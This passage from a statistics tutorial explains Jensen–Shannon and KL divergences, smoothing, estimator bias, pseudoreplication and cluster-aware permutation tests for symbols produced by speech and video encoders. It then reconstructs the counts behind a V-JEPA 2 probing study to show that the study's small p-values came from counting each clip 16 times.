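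The same proof works for unequal weights. If a share w of the inputs comes from A, M becomes wP + (1 − w)Q, and

JSD_w(P, Q) = w KL(P‖M) + (1 − w) KL(Q‖M)

equals the mutual information for that mix of conditions. Its maximum is the entropy of the label, which is 0.81 bits when w is ¾. In *Generalization of Entropy Based Divergence Measures for Symbolic Sequence Analysis*, Ré and Azad (2014) weight DNA sequences by their length, so their divergence is the plug-in mutual information between a symbol and the sequence it came from.

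Many programs weight the conditions equally, regardless of how many inputs each has. Unlike mutual information, the result does not change with the mix of conditions. It estimates the value a balanced experiment would have given, which makes it easier to compare studies that sampled the conditions in different proportions.

Unequal weights affect the guessing problem more. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) gives the probability that the best guess is wrong as ½ − TV(w₁P, w₂Q), where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of the two conditions and the total variation is half the sum of |w₁p(s) − w₂q(s)|. With shares of ¾ for A and ¼ for B, the error is 25%, the same as for always guessing A. Every symbol is still more likely to have come from A than from B, so seeing it never changes the best guess, even though it carries 0.0141 nats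 of information.

*Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (Dorent, Golland and Wells, 2025) studies another quantity with a confusingly similar name, the JSD between the joint distribution of two variables and the product of their marginals. This also measures dependence but does not equal mutual information. For the invented table it is about 0.0047 nats, a quarter of the mutual information. A paper therefore has to state which two distributions it compared.

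### Missing symbols and smoothing

If a symbol occurs under P but never under Q, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, because a single occurrence would rule out Q. DeDeo and colleagues call such a symbol a "magic word" and warn that sparse sampling can create one by chance. Resampling the data cannot provide error bars, because some resamples would contain new magic words.

Researchers often avoid the infinity by smoothing, which means adding a small number to every count. The size of that number can determine the result. Suppose the ten inputs under A that received symbol 4 had received symbol 3 instead. The counts under A would be 40, 30, 30 and 0, and those under B would still be 25, 30, 25 and 20.

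| Added to every count | KL(Q‖P), in nats | JSD, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | infinite | 0.079 |
| 0.000001 | 3.20 | 0.079 |
| 0.01 | 1.36 | 0.079 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.063 |

Symbol 4 makes up 20% of the inputs under B, so every tenfold reduction in a small added count raises the KL divergence by about 0.2 × ln 10, or 0.46 nats. The values in that column therefore depend on the added count and are not properties of the network. In the other direction, KL(P‖Q) is 0.24 nats without any smoothing.

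The JSD does not need smoothing, because M gives some probability to every symbol that occurs under either condition. Smoothing can still distort the JSD if the codebook is large. With 2,048 entries and 1,000 inputs per condition, adding one to every count would make about two thirds of each distribution uniform, so the two distributions would look more similar than they are. A study that needs the KL divergence for some other reason should report the added count and show how the result changes with it.

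### Square roots, bits and nats

The square root of the JSD is the Jensen–Shannon distance. Unlike the JSD, it satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. For example, the JSD between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 1 bit, but each is only 0.31 bits from (0.5, 0.5), so going through (0.5, 0.5) totals 0.62 bits. With square roots, the direct distance is 1 and the indirect distance is 1.12. The Jensen–Shannon distance is therefore better for clustering conditions or drawing them on a map, while the JSD is the quantity to compare with mutual information.

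Software does not use the names "Jensen-Shannon divergence" and "Jensen-Shannon distance" consistently. The `jensenshannon` function in the Python library SciPy returns the distance, which is the square root of the divergence, and uses natural logarithms unless the user chooses another base. Drost's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence* documents a function in the R package philentropy that returns the divergence itself, in bits by default, but a user reported on GitHub that the package labelled the result a distance. The *Square Root Jensen-Shannon Divergence* page for mothur, a program for comparing microbial communities, abbreviates the square root as JSD.

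The invented table can therefore produce four different numbers:

| | Bits | Maximum | Nats | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.027 | 1 | 0.0186 | 0.693 |
| Distance (square root) | 0.164 | 1 | 0.136 | 0.833 |

The symbol removes 2.7% of the uncertainty about the condition, but someone who took SciPy's 0.136 for a divergence in nats would conclude that it removes about 20%. Running a program on (1, 0) and (0, 1) helps identify its convention. A result of 0.693 means a divergence in nats, 0.833 means the square root of that divergence, and 1 means either the divergence in bits or its root. Running the program on (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) distinguishes the last two, because the divergence is 0.31 bits and its root is 0.56.

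### Why identical sources never show zero

Estimated distances share the upward bias of the plug-in estimate, so two samples from the same distribution almost never show a distance of zero. In *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model Monitoring*, Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026) derive the distribution of this error for samples of m and n observations in K categories. If both samples come from the same source and the expected counts are large, the estimated JSD in nats behaves like

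⅛ (1/m + 1/n) × χ²

where χ² has K − 1 degrees of freedom and so an average of K − 1. For KL the factor is ½ instead of ⅛, so its floor is four times as high. In their simulations with 10 categories and 500 observations per sample, the JSD averaged 0.0023 nats and KL 0.0091, close to the predicted 0.0023 and 0.0090.

For the invented table, the formula gives 0.0075 nats, the same as the bias of the plug-in mutual information. Taking the square root makes the floor look higher, at about 0.08 on average, compared with the observed distance of 0.136. Total variation has a floor too. If the symbols were independent of the condition, samples of this size would give an average total variation of about 0.10, and the best guess would appear to be right almost 55% of the time.

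Larger codebooks increase the distance expected by chance. With 500 symbols and 5,000 independent frames per condition, a codebook whose symbols are unrelated to the condition would have an average JSD of about 0.025 nats and a distance of about 0.16, which is more than the invented table's 0.136.

The floor also depends on the smaller of the two samples, which can distort comparisons among many conditions. With 50 symbols, two phones with 5,000 frames each have a floor of about 0.0025 nats. If one of them has only 250 frames, the floor is about 0.026 nats, ten times as high. Rare phones would therefore tend to lie far from all the others on a map based on these distances, even if their symbols were not unusual.

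When a few symbols are common and very many are rare, as with words, the bias of the estimated Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) falls slowly as data is added. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, study distributions in which the frequency of the r-th most common symbol is proportional to r^−γ, with γ above 1. The number of distinct symbols keeps growing with the sample size N, and the bias falls only as N^(−1+1/γ). If γ is 1.5, halving the bias takes eight times as much data. The decline was equally slow with four entropy estimators, including the Miller–Madow correction. A finite codebook eventually runs out of new symbols, but a realistic sample may never include all the sequences of several symbols.

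Gerlach and colleagues found that a related divergence, based on squared probabilities, was the most robust for measuring change in English vocabulary. For two equally weighted distributions, it equals ¼ Σ (p(s) − q(s))², which is twice the quantity the USP test estimates. Its bias falls as 1/N even with these heavy tails. But rare symbols hardly affect it, and in English the rarer words had changed faster than the common ones.

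### A threshold from shuffled labels

A permutation test estimates the distances a particular sample would produce if symbols and conditions were independent. The mean distance over the shuffled tables estimates the floor, and the 95th percentile gives a threshold for rejecting independence at the 5% level. For the invented table, the chi-squared approximation puts the floor at 0.0075 nats and the threshold at 0.0195 nats. The observed distance of 0.0186 nats is well above the floor but just below the threshold.

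The G-test gave the same result because, with equal numbers of inputs per condition, G is a fixed multiple of the JSD. G, mutual information, the JSD and its square root therefore rank the shuffled tables in the same order and give the same permutation p-value. Total variation ranks the tables differently and can give a different p-value.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend permutation tests when the expected counts are too small for the chi-squared formula. Even with 200 observations per sample in their simulations, the KL test falsely rejected the null hypothesis up to 7.1% of the time at an intended 5%, compared with about 4.3% for the JSD test. The KL test also detected real differences more often, 32% of the time against 27%, but at least part of that advantage probably came from its looser threshold. Setting both thresholds by shuffling the labels would make the detection rates comparable.

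If the researcher corrects the estimate by subtracting the shuffled mean, they should subtract it before taking the square root. For the invented table, the corrected divergence is 0.0111 nats and its square root is 0.105. Subtracting the average shuffled distance from the observed distance would give 0.057, about half as much.

### Symbols with nearby codebook vectors

All three measures compare the probabilities one symbol at a time, so renumbering the symbols would not change them. They also ignore where the codebook vectors lie. If every input under condition A receives symbol 1 and every input under condition B receives symbol 2, the JSD is 1 bit whether the two vectors are almost identical or far apart. If they are almost identical, a slight difference in loudness could switch an input from one symbol to the other.

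Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) takes similarity into account. It needs a kernel k, a function that gives 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For symbols, its square is

MMD² = Σ_s Σ_t (p(s) − q(s)) (p(t) − q(t)) k(e_s, e_t)

where e_s and e_t are the codebook vectors of symbols s and t. If all the vectors are far apart, only the terms with s = t remain, and MMD² for the invented table is 0.035. If symbols 1 and 4 have similar vectors, with a kernel value of 0.9, it falls to 0.008, because the condition mostly moves inputs between two similar vectors. If symbols 3 and 4 are the similar pair, it rises to 0.044, because both are more common under B and their differences reinforce each other. The JSD is 0.0186 nats in all three cases.

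MMD compares only the average positions of the two distributions in a space defined by the kernel. *The Representation Jensen-Rényi Divergence* (Hoyos Osorio, Skean and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure that uses all the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between data points. In permutation tests with 250 points per sample, one setting of this measure performed about as well as MMD, while higher settings better detected a difference in variance.

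Any such measure depends on how quickly the kernel falls with distance. *The Representation Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2023) shows that a kernel-based version of the JSD can reach its maximum trivially if the kernel is so narrow that every point seems unrelated to all the others. Codebook vectors avoid this extreme because inputs with the same symbol have identical vectors, so with a very narrow kernel the measure becomes the ordinary JSD between the symbol distributions.

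Whether the distance should account for similarity between symbols depends on what uses them. A codec's decoder works with the symbols' vectors, so replacing one with a near-duplicate may hardly change the sound. A language model trained on token numbers does not automatically have access to the similarity between vectors, so the ordinary JSD seems more relevant for it.

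## What counts as one observation

The inputs in the invented table were independent by construction, but real symbols usually come in groups. Mimi's first codebook produces 125 tokens from ten seconds of speech, and V-JEPA 2 produces 1,568 vectors from one video clip, each of which gets a symbol. Symbols from the same input tend to resemble each other because they share a speaker and a microphone, or a background and lighting. A test that counts each symbol as a separate observation overstates the evidence, an error called pseudoreplication.

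### Data points and independent samples

*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes pseudoreplication as confusing the number of data points with the number of independent samples. In its example, two rats come from a population whose true average on some measure is 50, and each rat is measured ten times. A t-test on all 20 measurements rejects the correct value of 50 (p = 0.00000027). Averaging each rat's measurements first leaves two numbers, and the test then gives p = 0.287. Measuring the same two rats a thousand times would give a precise average for those two rats but add almost no information about the population.

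The right unit depends on what the condition applies to. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* distinguishes the experimental unit, the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment, from the observational unit, the smallest entity that supplies a measurement. An action label applies to a whole clip, so every patch of an archery clip is labeled "archery", including the patches of sky. The clip is therefore the experimental unit, and the patch is only an observational unit.

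Researchers may resist counting the larger unit if their hypothesis is about the smaller one. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, give the example of treating pregnant rodents to learn about their offspring. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed published experiments of this type and found pseudoreplication in 46% of them. Another 22% had clearly replicated the right unit, and the rest reported too little information to judge. The same mistake is easy to make in codebook studies, because the symbols describe patches or frames but the labels often describe whole inputs.

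The right unit also depends on how far the conclusion is meant to generalize. If five speakers each record 200 sentences, the sentences may serve as units for a claim about those five people, but a claim about speakers in general has only five units. Similarly, a claim about one frozen network needs many inputs but only one network, whereas a claim that a training method produces phonetic codes needs several training runs. Higy and colleagues trained each configuration three times, which helps with claims about the training method.

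### The design effect

A simple formula describes the effect of dependence within inputs. Suppose N inputs each yield m symbols. For a given symbol, each observation scores 1 if it is that symbol and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the symbol's frequency. Suppose also that each score has variance σ², any two scores from the same input have correlation r, and different inputs are independent.

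1. The sum of the m scores from one input has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ². The second term comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of scores, each with covariance rσ².
2. This equals mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)r].
3. The overall frequency is the sum over all N inputs divided by Nm, so its variance is σ²/(Nm) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

With independent observations the variance would be σ²/(Nm). The factor in brackets is the design effect:

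design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the formula to Kish, who worked on survey sampling. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would estimate the frequency equally well.

If r is 0, every observation counts in full, and if r is 1, the m symbols from an input are copies of each other and count as one observation. Even a weak correlation matters when m is large. With 1,568 symbols per clip and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 79 and each clip is worth about 20 independent observations. Adding more patches could not raise this above 1/r, which is 20. With a correlation of 0.2, each clip is worth about five.

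Suppose the 100 observations per condition in the invented table were ten frames from each of ten recordings, with a correlation of 0.3 between frames from the same recording. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, so the 200 observations are equivalent to about 54 independent ones. Dividing the χ² of 7.35 by 3.7 gives 1.99, which raises the p-value from 0.06 to 0.58. If the symbols were independent of the condition, an uncorrected test at the 5% level would reject independence in about 55% of such experiments.

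Lazic quotes a comparable false rejection rate for the t-test, 37% instead of 5%, when each of two groups has ten measurements and a within-group correlation of 0.30.

Dependence between frames also increases the upward bias of the plug-in estimate of mutual information by roughly the same factor, because the frequencies fluctuate more than they would if the frames were independent. In the example with ten recordings per condition, the bias would rise from 0.0075 to about 0.028 nats, which is more than the observed estimate of 0.0186. A Miller–Madow correction based on the number of frames would remove only about a quarter of the bias.

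### Measuring the correlation instead of guessing it

The correlation can be estimated from the data. For language model tests with several questions about the same passage, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which add up the products of deviations within each group:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum covers all pairs of different observations i and j from the same group. If scores within a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. A symbol's frequency is also an average of scores, so the formula applies to it.

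Miller computed both standard errors for real models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. Squaring the ratio gives a design effect of about 9.3, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 given an average of 16 questions per passage. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.3. On RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage, clustering raised the standard error by only 10%.

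Such errors become unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* cites a customary minimum of about 50 and says that with 11 to 20 groups, tests at a nominal 5% level falsely reject the null hypothesis in 8% to 12% of cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also reports failures of these large-sample intervals in simulations with clustered questions. A study with ten clips per action is well within the unreliable range, so it needs a method that works with few inputs.

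### Keeping the input whole

The most direct remedy is to reduce each input to one symbol, such as its most frequent one, and then apply an ordinary test. If the inputs are independent, so are the resulting observations. But keeping only the most frequent symbol can hide a difference between conditions. If symbol 5 covers 95% of the patches in every archery clip and 60% in every bowling clip, all the clips receive symbol 5 and the table shows no dependence. Drawing one symbol at random from each input avoids this problem but discards most of the data.

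It is usually better to keep every input's full set of symbol frequencies and permute whole inputs:

1. For each input, calculate the share of its observations that received each symbol.
2. Average these shares over the inputs under each condition, and calculate a statistic such as total variation or the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the averages.
3. Shuffle the condition labels among the inputs, so that all the symbols from one input move together, and calculate the statistic again.
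4. Repeat many times and compute the p-value as in any permutation test.

The shuffled tables then vary as much as real groups of inputs do, whatever the correlation within inputs, so the test doesn't require an estimate of r. Averaging shares also gives short and long recordings equal weight. Pooling the raw counts would let one long recording dominate its condition.

A permutation test can give misleadingly small p-values if it shuffles observations that are not independent. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), which studies the shape of models' hidden vectors during training, shows that treating 64 overlapping subsamples as independent in a permutation test drives p far below 0.05. The paper therefore relies on effect sizes at a coarser level.

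Permuting whole inputs can't produce a small p-value when there are few inputs. Three clips per condition allow only 20 labellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, however many patches the clips contain.

### Conditions that change within an input

Phonemes differ from action labels because one recording contains many of them. If each recording supplies m frames of one phoneme and m of another, and any two of its frames have correlation r, the difference between the two frequencies has variance

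2σ²(1 − r) / (Nm)

This variance is smaller than the 2σ²/(Nm) for independent frames, because whatever the frames share, such as the microphone, affects both phonemes and cancels in the subtraction. Treating the frames as independent would therefore make the test too conservative.

Frames from the same vowel are usually much more correlated than frames from different vowels. With 20-millisecond frames, a 100-millisecond vowel supplies five frames. If their correlation is 0.8, the design effect within the vowel is 4.2, so the five frames are equivalent to about 1.2 independent frames. Counting one symbol per spoken phoneme removes this source of dependence, though different examples of a phoneme may still be correlated if they come from the same speaker.

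A sign-flip test keeps the recording as the unit in such a design. For each recording, the researcher calculates the difference in a symbol's frequency between the two phonemes. If the symbol is independent of the phoneme, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so repeatedly reversing the signs of randomly chosen differences shows the range of results expected by chance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses sign-flip and permutation tests to study language models trained on bad advice. Nadaf drew as many as 50 answers to the same question but treated the question as the unit. One comparison of two training sets uses paired differences over 75 groups of prompts.

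### Rao–Scott corrections

A researcher may want to keep the table of all observations, perhaps because there are hundreds of inputs and the individual cells are of interest. The Rao–Scott correction, from survey analysis, adjusts χ² for the clustering. Its simplest version divides χ² by the average design effect, as in the example with ten recordings per condition, and compares the result with the ordinary chi-squared distribution.

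A single average can be inaccurate because symbols cluster to different degrees. A symbol for silence may fill long stretches of some recordings and have a high correlation within them, while a symbol for the burst of a "t" occurs once at a time. Under independence, the clustered χ² behaves like a weighted sum

δ₁W₁ + δ₂W₂ + … + δ_dW_d

where d is the ordinary number of degrees of freedom, each W is an independent chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, and the weights δ are design effects for different combinations of cells. Dividing by their average gives the sum the right mean but leaves its spread too large if the weights differ. The second-order correction also divides by 1 + a², where a is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and uses d/(1 + a²) degrees of freedom.

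The Rao–Scott correction estimates its weights from the variation between inputs, so it needs many more inputs than degrees of freedom. A table of 500 symbols and 40 phones has 19,461 degrees of freedom, and few speech collections have enough speakers to meet that requirement. Permuting whole inputs seems preferable whenever each label applies to a whole input, with Rao–Scott as a fast approximation for small tables and large collections.

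### Time shifts for long recordings

If a study has only one long recording, such as an hour of video in which the activity keeps changing, it has no other inputs to permute. Shuffling the labels of individual frames would destroy the tendency of neighbouring frames to share a label, so the shuffled tables would vary too little.

A circular time shift preserves that tendency. The researcher slides the sequence of labels along the sequence of symbols by a random amount, moves the labels that run off the end to the beginning, and recalculates the statistic. Only the alignment between the two sequences changes. The p-value comes from comparing the statistic for the real alignment with the statistics for many shifted ones.

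Persistence reduces the effective number of observations when both the symbols and the labels have it. Suppose the correlation between observations k steps apart is 0.9^k for both the symbol's scores and the label's. The standard large-sample formula then multiplies the number of observations by (1 − 0.81)/(1 + 0.81), where 0.81 is 0.9 × 0.9. Ten minutes of Mimi tokens, or 7,500 observations, would count as about 790 independent ones. If the labels changed at random from one token to the next, the factor would be 1, however persistent the symbols were.

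Time shifts of only a frame or two nearly reproduce the real alignment, so they aren't useful comparisons. If conditions typically persist for 30 seconds, ten minutes contain only about 20 clearly different alignments, too few to support a p-value much below 0.05. The method also assumes that the recording's statistical properties stay similar throughout. If the light fades steadily over an hour while the activity moves from sport to cooking, most shifts will break up the match between the two trends, and the symbols may appear to track the activity when they respond only to the light. When there are several recordings of similar length, pairing the symbols of one with the labels of another is a better comparison.

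### Liu's symbols for video

Liu's *Probing the Latent World* (March 2026) shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Liu used up to ten clips each of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jump and marching. The frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder received 16 frames per clip and returned 1,568 vectors, one for each of 196 patches at each of eight time steps. Forty-eight clips therefore gave 75,264 vectors for training the quantiser.

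The quantiser reduces each vector from 1,024 to 256 numbers, scales it to length 1 and assigns it to the nearest of eight codebook vectors. Training adjusted both this reduction and the codebook. According to Liu's method section, each clip contributes one symbol to the comparisons between actions, the most frequent of its 1,568 symbols.

Liu used pairs of actions to represent physical differences: archery and bowling for grip angle, kite flying and high jump for object shape, and marching and archery for movement timing. All three pairs met the study's threshold of p < 0.01.

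| | Archery and bowling | Kite flying and high jump | Marching and archery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published p-value | 0.000119 | 0.000119 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Published mutual information ("bits") | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.117 |
| Published Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.343 |

Symbol 5 was the most common symbol for every action. Nearly all the archery clips and about 90% of the bowling clips received it, and the other bowling clips received symbol 4. Liu attributes this overlap to a compact representation in which actions share most of their structure and differ in degree.

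### Reconstructing the counts

Liu gives rounded frequencies and not the counts behind them. With ten clips per action, the frequencies for the first pair correspond to this table:

| | Symbol 5 | Symbol 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Archery | 10 | 0 |
| Bowling | 9 | 1 |

The symbol counts for archery and bowling differ by only one clip. The expected counts are 9.5 and 0.5 in each row, so χ² is 2 × 0.25/9.5 + 2 × 0.25/0.5, or 1.05. With one degree of freedom, the p-value is 0.305. The expected counts of 0.5 are far too small for the approximation, but Fisher's exact test gives an even higher p-value of 1.0, because the one clip with symbol 4 had to belong to one action or the other, and both tables are equally probable.

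The published 0.000119 appears if each clip is counted 16 times. The rows become 160 and 0 for archery, and 144 and 16 for bowling. Yates's correction, which many programs apply to two-by-two tables, subtracts a half from each gap between observed and expected counts before squaring it. The gaps are all 8, so the corrected statistic is

χ² = 7.5² × (2/152 + 2/8) = 14.80

and its p-value with one degree of freedom is 0.000119. Counting each clip 15 or 17 times would give 0.00021 or 0.00007, so the match is quite specific.

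The information measures fit the same table. Its mutual information is 0.036 nats, or 0.052 bits, so the published figure has the wrong unit. The square root of 0.036 nats is 0.190, so the published "divergence" is the Jensen–Shannon distance in natural units, which SciPy's function returns by default. With nine clips per action and one clip differing from the rest, the mutual information would be 0.040 nats, which supports the assumption of ten clips per action.

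The frequencies for marching, about 70%, 20% and 10%, give counts of 7, 2 and 1, compared with 10, 0 and 0 for archery. The mutual information is 0.117 nats (0.169 bits), and the square root of the value in nats is 0.342, which matches the published value within rounding. Counting each clip once gives a χ² of 3.53 with two degrees of freedom.

| | Archery and bowling | Marching and archery |
|---|---|---|
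| χ², each clip counted once | 1.05 | 3.53 |
| p-value | 0.305 | 0.17 |
| Fisher's exact p-value | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| χ², each clip counted 16 times | 14.80 | 56.5 |
| p-value | 0.000119 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |

The last column omits Yates's correction, which does not normally apply to tables larger than two by two. That column's final p-value agrees with Liu's "below 10⁻¹⁰".

This is a reconstruction, and confirming it would require the symbol assigned to each clip. But the single assumption that ten clips per action were each counted 16 times reproduces the p-values, the mutual information and the distances. It is less certain why each clip was counted 16 times. Liu sampled 16 frames per clip, and an earlier version of the study produced 16 symbols per clip, so the software may have kept recording each clip's symbol once per frame. If it had recorded the symbol once for each of the 1,568 patches, χ²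 would have been about 1,650 and the p-value extremely small.

Sixteen copies of one symbol have a correlation of 1, so the design effect is 1 + 15 × 1 = 16. Dividing the inflated table's uncorrected χ² of 16.84 by 16 gives 1.05, the same as for the original table.

The reconstruction also suggests that Liu's paper lists seven degrees of freedom by mistake and that the test itself used one. With seven, a χ² of 14.80 would give a p-value of 0.039, which is above the study's threshold of 0.01. The published p-value fits one degree of freedom, so the software apparently dropped the unused symbols.

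### What ten clips can show

The pair kite flying and high jump has the same three published results as the pair archery and bowling. In the reconstruction, the kite-flying clips split 9 to 1 and the high-jump clips 10 to 0. With ten clips per action, any pair that differs by one stray clip has a mutual information of 0.036 nats. This is a simpler explanation for the match than Liu's interpretation that the two pairs are about equally far apart in V-JEPA 2's representation.

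When the labels of the 20 archery and bowling clips are shuffled, the one clip with symbol 4 is labeled either archery or bowling, and the mutual information is the same in both cases. The shuffled mean therefore equals the observed 0.036 nats, and subtracting it leaves exactly zero. For marching and archery, the mean over all possible shuffles is 0.071 nats, and subtracting it from the observed 0.117 leaves 0.046.

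Liu also argues that the larger distance for marching and archery fits a model trained to predict how a scene continues over time. But that difference comes from three stray marching clips out of ten, compared with one stray bowling clip out of ten. Fisher's test on these counts gives a p-value of 0.58, so the ranking of the physical properties has little support.

Archery appears in two of the comparisons and has the same dominant symbol in both, which Liu presents as evidence that the symbol captures something stable about archery. The agreement was guaranteed if both comparisons used the same clips, since the frozen encoder and trained quantiser always give the same clip the same symbol. Liu acknowledges this about a separate stability check, in which each of six clips got the same symbol on all 20 passes. The repeats verify that the software is deterministic but add no observations.

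Ten clips per action provide very little power, so these results do not show that V-JEPA 2 represents archery and bowling alike. If all ten archery clips received symbol 5, Fisher's test would reject independence at the 5% level only if at least five bowling clips received symbol 4, and at Liu's 1% level only if at least seven did. If the true frequencies were those in the reconstructed table, the test would need roughly 75 clips of each action to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. By the same approximation, slightly under 30 clips of each would be enough for marching and archery.

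Reducing each clip to its most frequent symbol may also have hidden real differences, because one symbol dominates everywhere. A test could instead compare the average shares of all the symbols, shuffling labels among clips. This would use the 1,568 symbols already available for each clip without counting any clip more than once, and it could find dependence that the published analysis missed.

### The ratio of 3.6 million

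Besides the p-values, Liu reports that the mutual information for archery and bowling is 3.6 million times that of a baseline made by feeding random noise through the system. The formula is

ratio = MI for the actions / (MI for noise + 10⁻⁸)

The 10⁻⁸ prevents division by zero. Dividing 0.036 and 0.117 by 10⁻⁸ gives 3.6 million and 11.7 million, the ratios Liu reports for marching and archery. The mutual information for noise must therefore have been zero or much smaller than 10⁻⁸, so each ratio is the mutual information multiplied by 100 million. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, the ratio of 3.6 million would have been 36,000.

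Liu's passing mark for the ratio was 5. When the baseline is zero, any mutual information above 0.00000005 passes, and one stray clip in 20 produces about 700,000 times that much. Liu cautions that the ratio is a check for bias in the codebook, not a measure of information. Even for checking bias, noise is a weak baseline because it does not show what the real clips would produce if their labels were arbitrary.

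### The earlier design and Liu's caveats

An earlier version of the study averaged the 196 patch vectors at each time step before assigning symbols. Its comparison of archery and bowling gave a p-value of 0.357, and Liu then switched to separate patches. Liu's reason is plausible, since averaging can dilute a small difference around the hands with a large area of background. But the change followed a nonsignificant result, and the final p-value does not account for the earlier attempt.

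The two versions may differ in codebook size as well as averaging. Liu says the earlier one used only 5% of its codebook. One active entry out of eight would be 12.5%, so the earlier codebook probably had more than eight entries. Still, the p-value of 0.357 is close to the 0.305 that the final design gives when each clip counts once.

Liu acknowledges pseudoreplication, cautioning that the tests treat a clip's 1,568 patches as independent, that the effective sample size is closer to the nine or ten clips per action, and that the p-values are not definitive. This conflicts with the method section, which describes one symbol per clip, and the reconstructed factor of 16 matches neither account. Liu leaves an analysis by clip to future work because there are so few clips. The result would probably be inconclusive for that reason, but the published frequencies already describe clips, so the calculation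 takes only a few lines.

The paper concedes that scenery may confound the comparisons and recommends a permutation test in future. Liu expects neither the lack of this test nor the Gaussian-noise baseline to affect the qualitative conclusions, because the p-values are far below the usual thresholds. But if the reconstruction is right, those p-values depend on counting each clip 16 times. The proposed test would reassign labels while preserving the number of tokens. It would have to move each clip's tokens together, because shuffling them separately would again treat each token as a separate observation.

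## Choosing the null model: shuffled labels, noise inputs and untrained networks

The choice of null model determines which claim a small p-value supports. The permutation test that Liu proposes would show whether the match between symbols and actions could be a coincidence, but not whether V-JEPA 2's training contributed to it, because the shuffled tables come from the same trained encoder as the real one. To test the effect of training, a researcher has to replace the encoder and keep the labels unchanged.

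| Null model | What the researcher replaces | What a higher value for the real system supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The pairing of inputs with labels | The symbols and the condition are dependent |
| Noise inputs | The inputs | The codebook and the analysis do not produce such values from arbitrary inputs |
| Untrained encoder | The encoder's learned weights | Training made the condition easier to recover from the symbols |
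| Random codebook | The learned codebook vectors | Learning the codebook helped |

A comparison with shuffled labels is enough to test whether symbols track a condition. If an untrained encoder's symbols track the condition equally well, the trained encoder's symbols still track it, but training does not explain why.

### What noise inputs can show

Mutual information does not measure whether a codebook favours some symbols, so the near-zero value for 30 noise inputs does not support Liu's conclusion that codebook bias could not explain the associations with actions. If all 30 inputs received the same symbol, the codebook would show the strongest possible preference, but the mutual information would be exactly zero because the symbol never varied. This is probably what happened, since two symbols used about equally often would have given an average estimate of about 0.017 nats by chance when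 the inputs were divided into two arbitrary groups of 15. The symbol frequencies for noise would show a preference directly, though real clips may produce vectors in a different region.

Noise is more useful when it removes exactly the structure under study. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each hidden vector of a network as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned list. The list resembles a codebook, except that several entries can be active at once. A language model wrote an explanation of when each direction was active, and the score measured how well the explanation predicted this. One control replaced the usual vector for each word or word fragment with random noise, drawn anew for each occurrence. The scores fell almost to chance, so the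 scoring method does not give high scores to arbitrary activity.

### The frozen-encoder argument

Liu's main reason for crediting V-JEPA 2 with the structure in the symbols does not involve a null model. The argument has these steps:

1. The encoder's weights stay fixed, so the encoder cannot adapt its vectors to the quantiser.
2. The quantiser never receives action labels, so it cannot build its cells around them.
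3. The quantiser computes each symbol from the encoder's vectors and nothing else.
4. The symbols depend on the action.
5. Therefore the encoder's vectors depend on the action.
6. Therefore the dependence comes from what the encoder learned in training.

Step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4 alone, because even a quantiser trained on the labels could not give a new clip's symbol any information that the encoder's vectors lacked. Step 2 guards against a quantiser that uses the labels to fit its cells to chance differences among the 48 training clips, which would create a dependence that disappears on new clips. Step 1 ensures that the conclusion applies to the published V-JEPA 2 and not to a version that changed during the experiment.

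Step 6 does not follow without the further premise that an untrained encoder would not have produced vectors that depend on the action, and Liu does not test this premise.

Liu also argues that if a researcher attaches a classifier or language model to an encoder, nobody can tell how much of the result comes from the attachment. This overstates the quantiser's advantage because, like the quantiser, an attachment that receives only the encoder's vectors cannot add information about a particular clip. A language model can make a description more fluent, or guess that an archer is probably outdoors, but it cannot distinguish two clips with identical vectors.

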